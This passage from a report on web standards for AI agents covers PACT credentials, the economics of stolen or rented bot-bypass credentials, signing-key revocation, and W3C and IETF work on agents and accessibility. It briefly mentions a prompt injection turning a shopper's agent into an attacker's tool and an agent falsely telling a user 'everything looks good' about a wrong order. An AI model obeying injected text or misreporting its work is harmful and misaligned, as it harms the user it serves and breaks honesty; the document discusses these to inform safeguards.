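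Proof that belongs to the user avoids much of this. If the switch user's own credential shows that he is within his limits, the supermarket has little reason to care whether OpenAI or a volunteer wrote his agent. This makes PACT more promising for small assistive tools than any list of approved agents. rud.is would also let websites speed up visitors with tokens but never penalise those without, give anyone whom issuers refuse a way to appeal, and make an explicit exception for accessibility tools.

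### Stolen and rented credentials

Anything that gets a visitor past a bot block has resale value. rud.is warns that attackers can steal credentials with malware or pay people to lend theirs.

Limiting how often each credential can be used makes renting one less valuable to an attacker. Suppose credentials rent for $1 a day and each allows ten login attempts on a website. An attacker who rents 1,000 of them can make 10,000 attempts. If one stolen password in a thousand works, the attacker gets into ten accounts at a cost of $100 each. If the only obstacle were a CAPTCHA that costs a tenth of a cent to solve, each account would cost $1. But if the attacker can use the same credentials on 100 websites in a day, each with its own limit, the cost with credentials also falls to $1 an account.

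Websites could prevent this by sharing one limit, and PACT allows a single company to manage limits for many of them. That company would have the kind of power that worries PACT's critics. A shared limit would also put disabled users at greater risk, because under Mozilla's design, bad behaviour on one website can reduce a person's access to every website in the group. If a prompt injection made the shopper's agent behave like an attacker's program, she could lose access to her supermarket, pharmacy and train booking websites at once. A sighted customer could go back to solving CAPTCHAs, but someone who can't solve them would need a quick way to appeal without one.

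A stolen signing key affects far more people than a rented credential, because it lets an attacker pose as the whole service. Meunier and Major's draft has no way to cancel a key immediately. The service can remove the key from its published list, but websites may keep accepting it until they next refresh their copies of the list, which takes a day in the draft's example. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Until a signature expires, anyone who intercepts a request with only the minimum protection can reuse its signature on any page of the same website.

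### W3C's work on agents

W3C has drafted a charter for an Agentic Web Working Group, which was still a proposal in mid-November. Flanagan reports that it would coordinate with two accessibility groups. One, Accessible Platform Architectures, reviews new web technologies for barriers to disabled people. The other maintains ARIA, a set of labels that developers add to a page's code so that screen readers can identify its buttons and menus.

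The proposal follows *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, a strategy paper that Le Hegaret (2026) prepared for the consortium's annual meeting in October. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web*, the paper calls for requiring approval before sensitive actions, protecting against prompt injection, and leaving ARIA unchanged. The last point is important to blind people because, if shops began to write ARIA labels for agents, screen readers would read the same text aloud, including any sales talk aimed at the agents.

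According to one industry figure in the paper, only 2.3% of agents' visits in June reached a checkout or payment page. W3C therefore still has time to influence how agents pay before many people depend on them. In September, it held a workshop in Zurich with the organisation that manages product barcodes, on shopping by humans and agents.

Its architecture group has also published a note, *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026), which describes software's duties of protection, honesty and loyalty to the person using it. According to the note, such software must serve its user first when her interests conflict with somebody else's. The note is not binding, but telling the shopper "everything looks good" about six boxes of eggs would be hard to reconcile with an agent's duty of honesty.

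However, companies do not need to wait for the accessibility groups. WebMCP, the proposal that lets shops offer actions directly to agents, is already on trial in Chrome and available in ChatGPT's browser. It is still only a draft from a W3C community group, as Nabors (2026) points out in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*.

Much of the relevant work also takes place outside W3C. The FIDO Alliance is responsible for passkeys and AP2, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is responsible for Web Bot Auth. The IETF's *WG Action*, the announcement that set up the Web Bot Auth group, explicitly includes agents that act for end users and tells the group to consider the burden on websites and bots. The IETF originally expected the main specification in April 2026, five months before the current draft. Mozilla plans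 to take PACT's cryptography to the IETF and only the part that runs in browsers to W3C. The two accessibility groups on W3C's list could therefore review how a browser asks for a token without having a formal say in who can get one.
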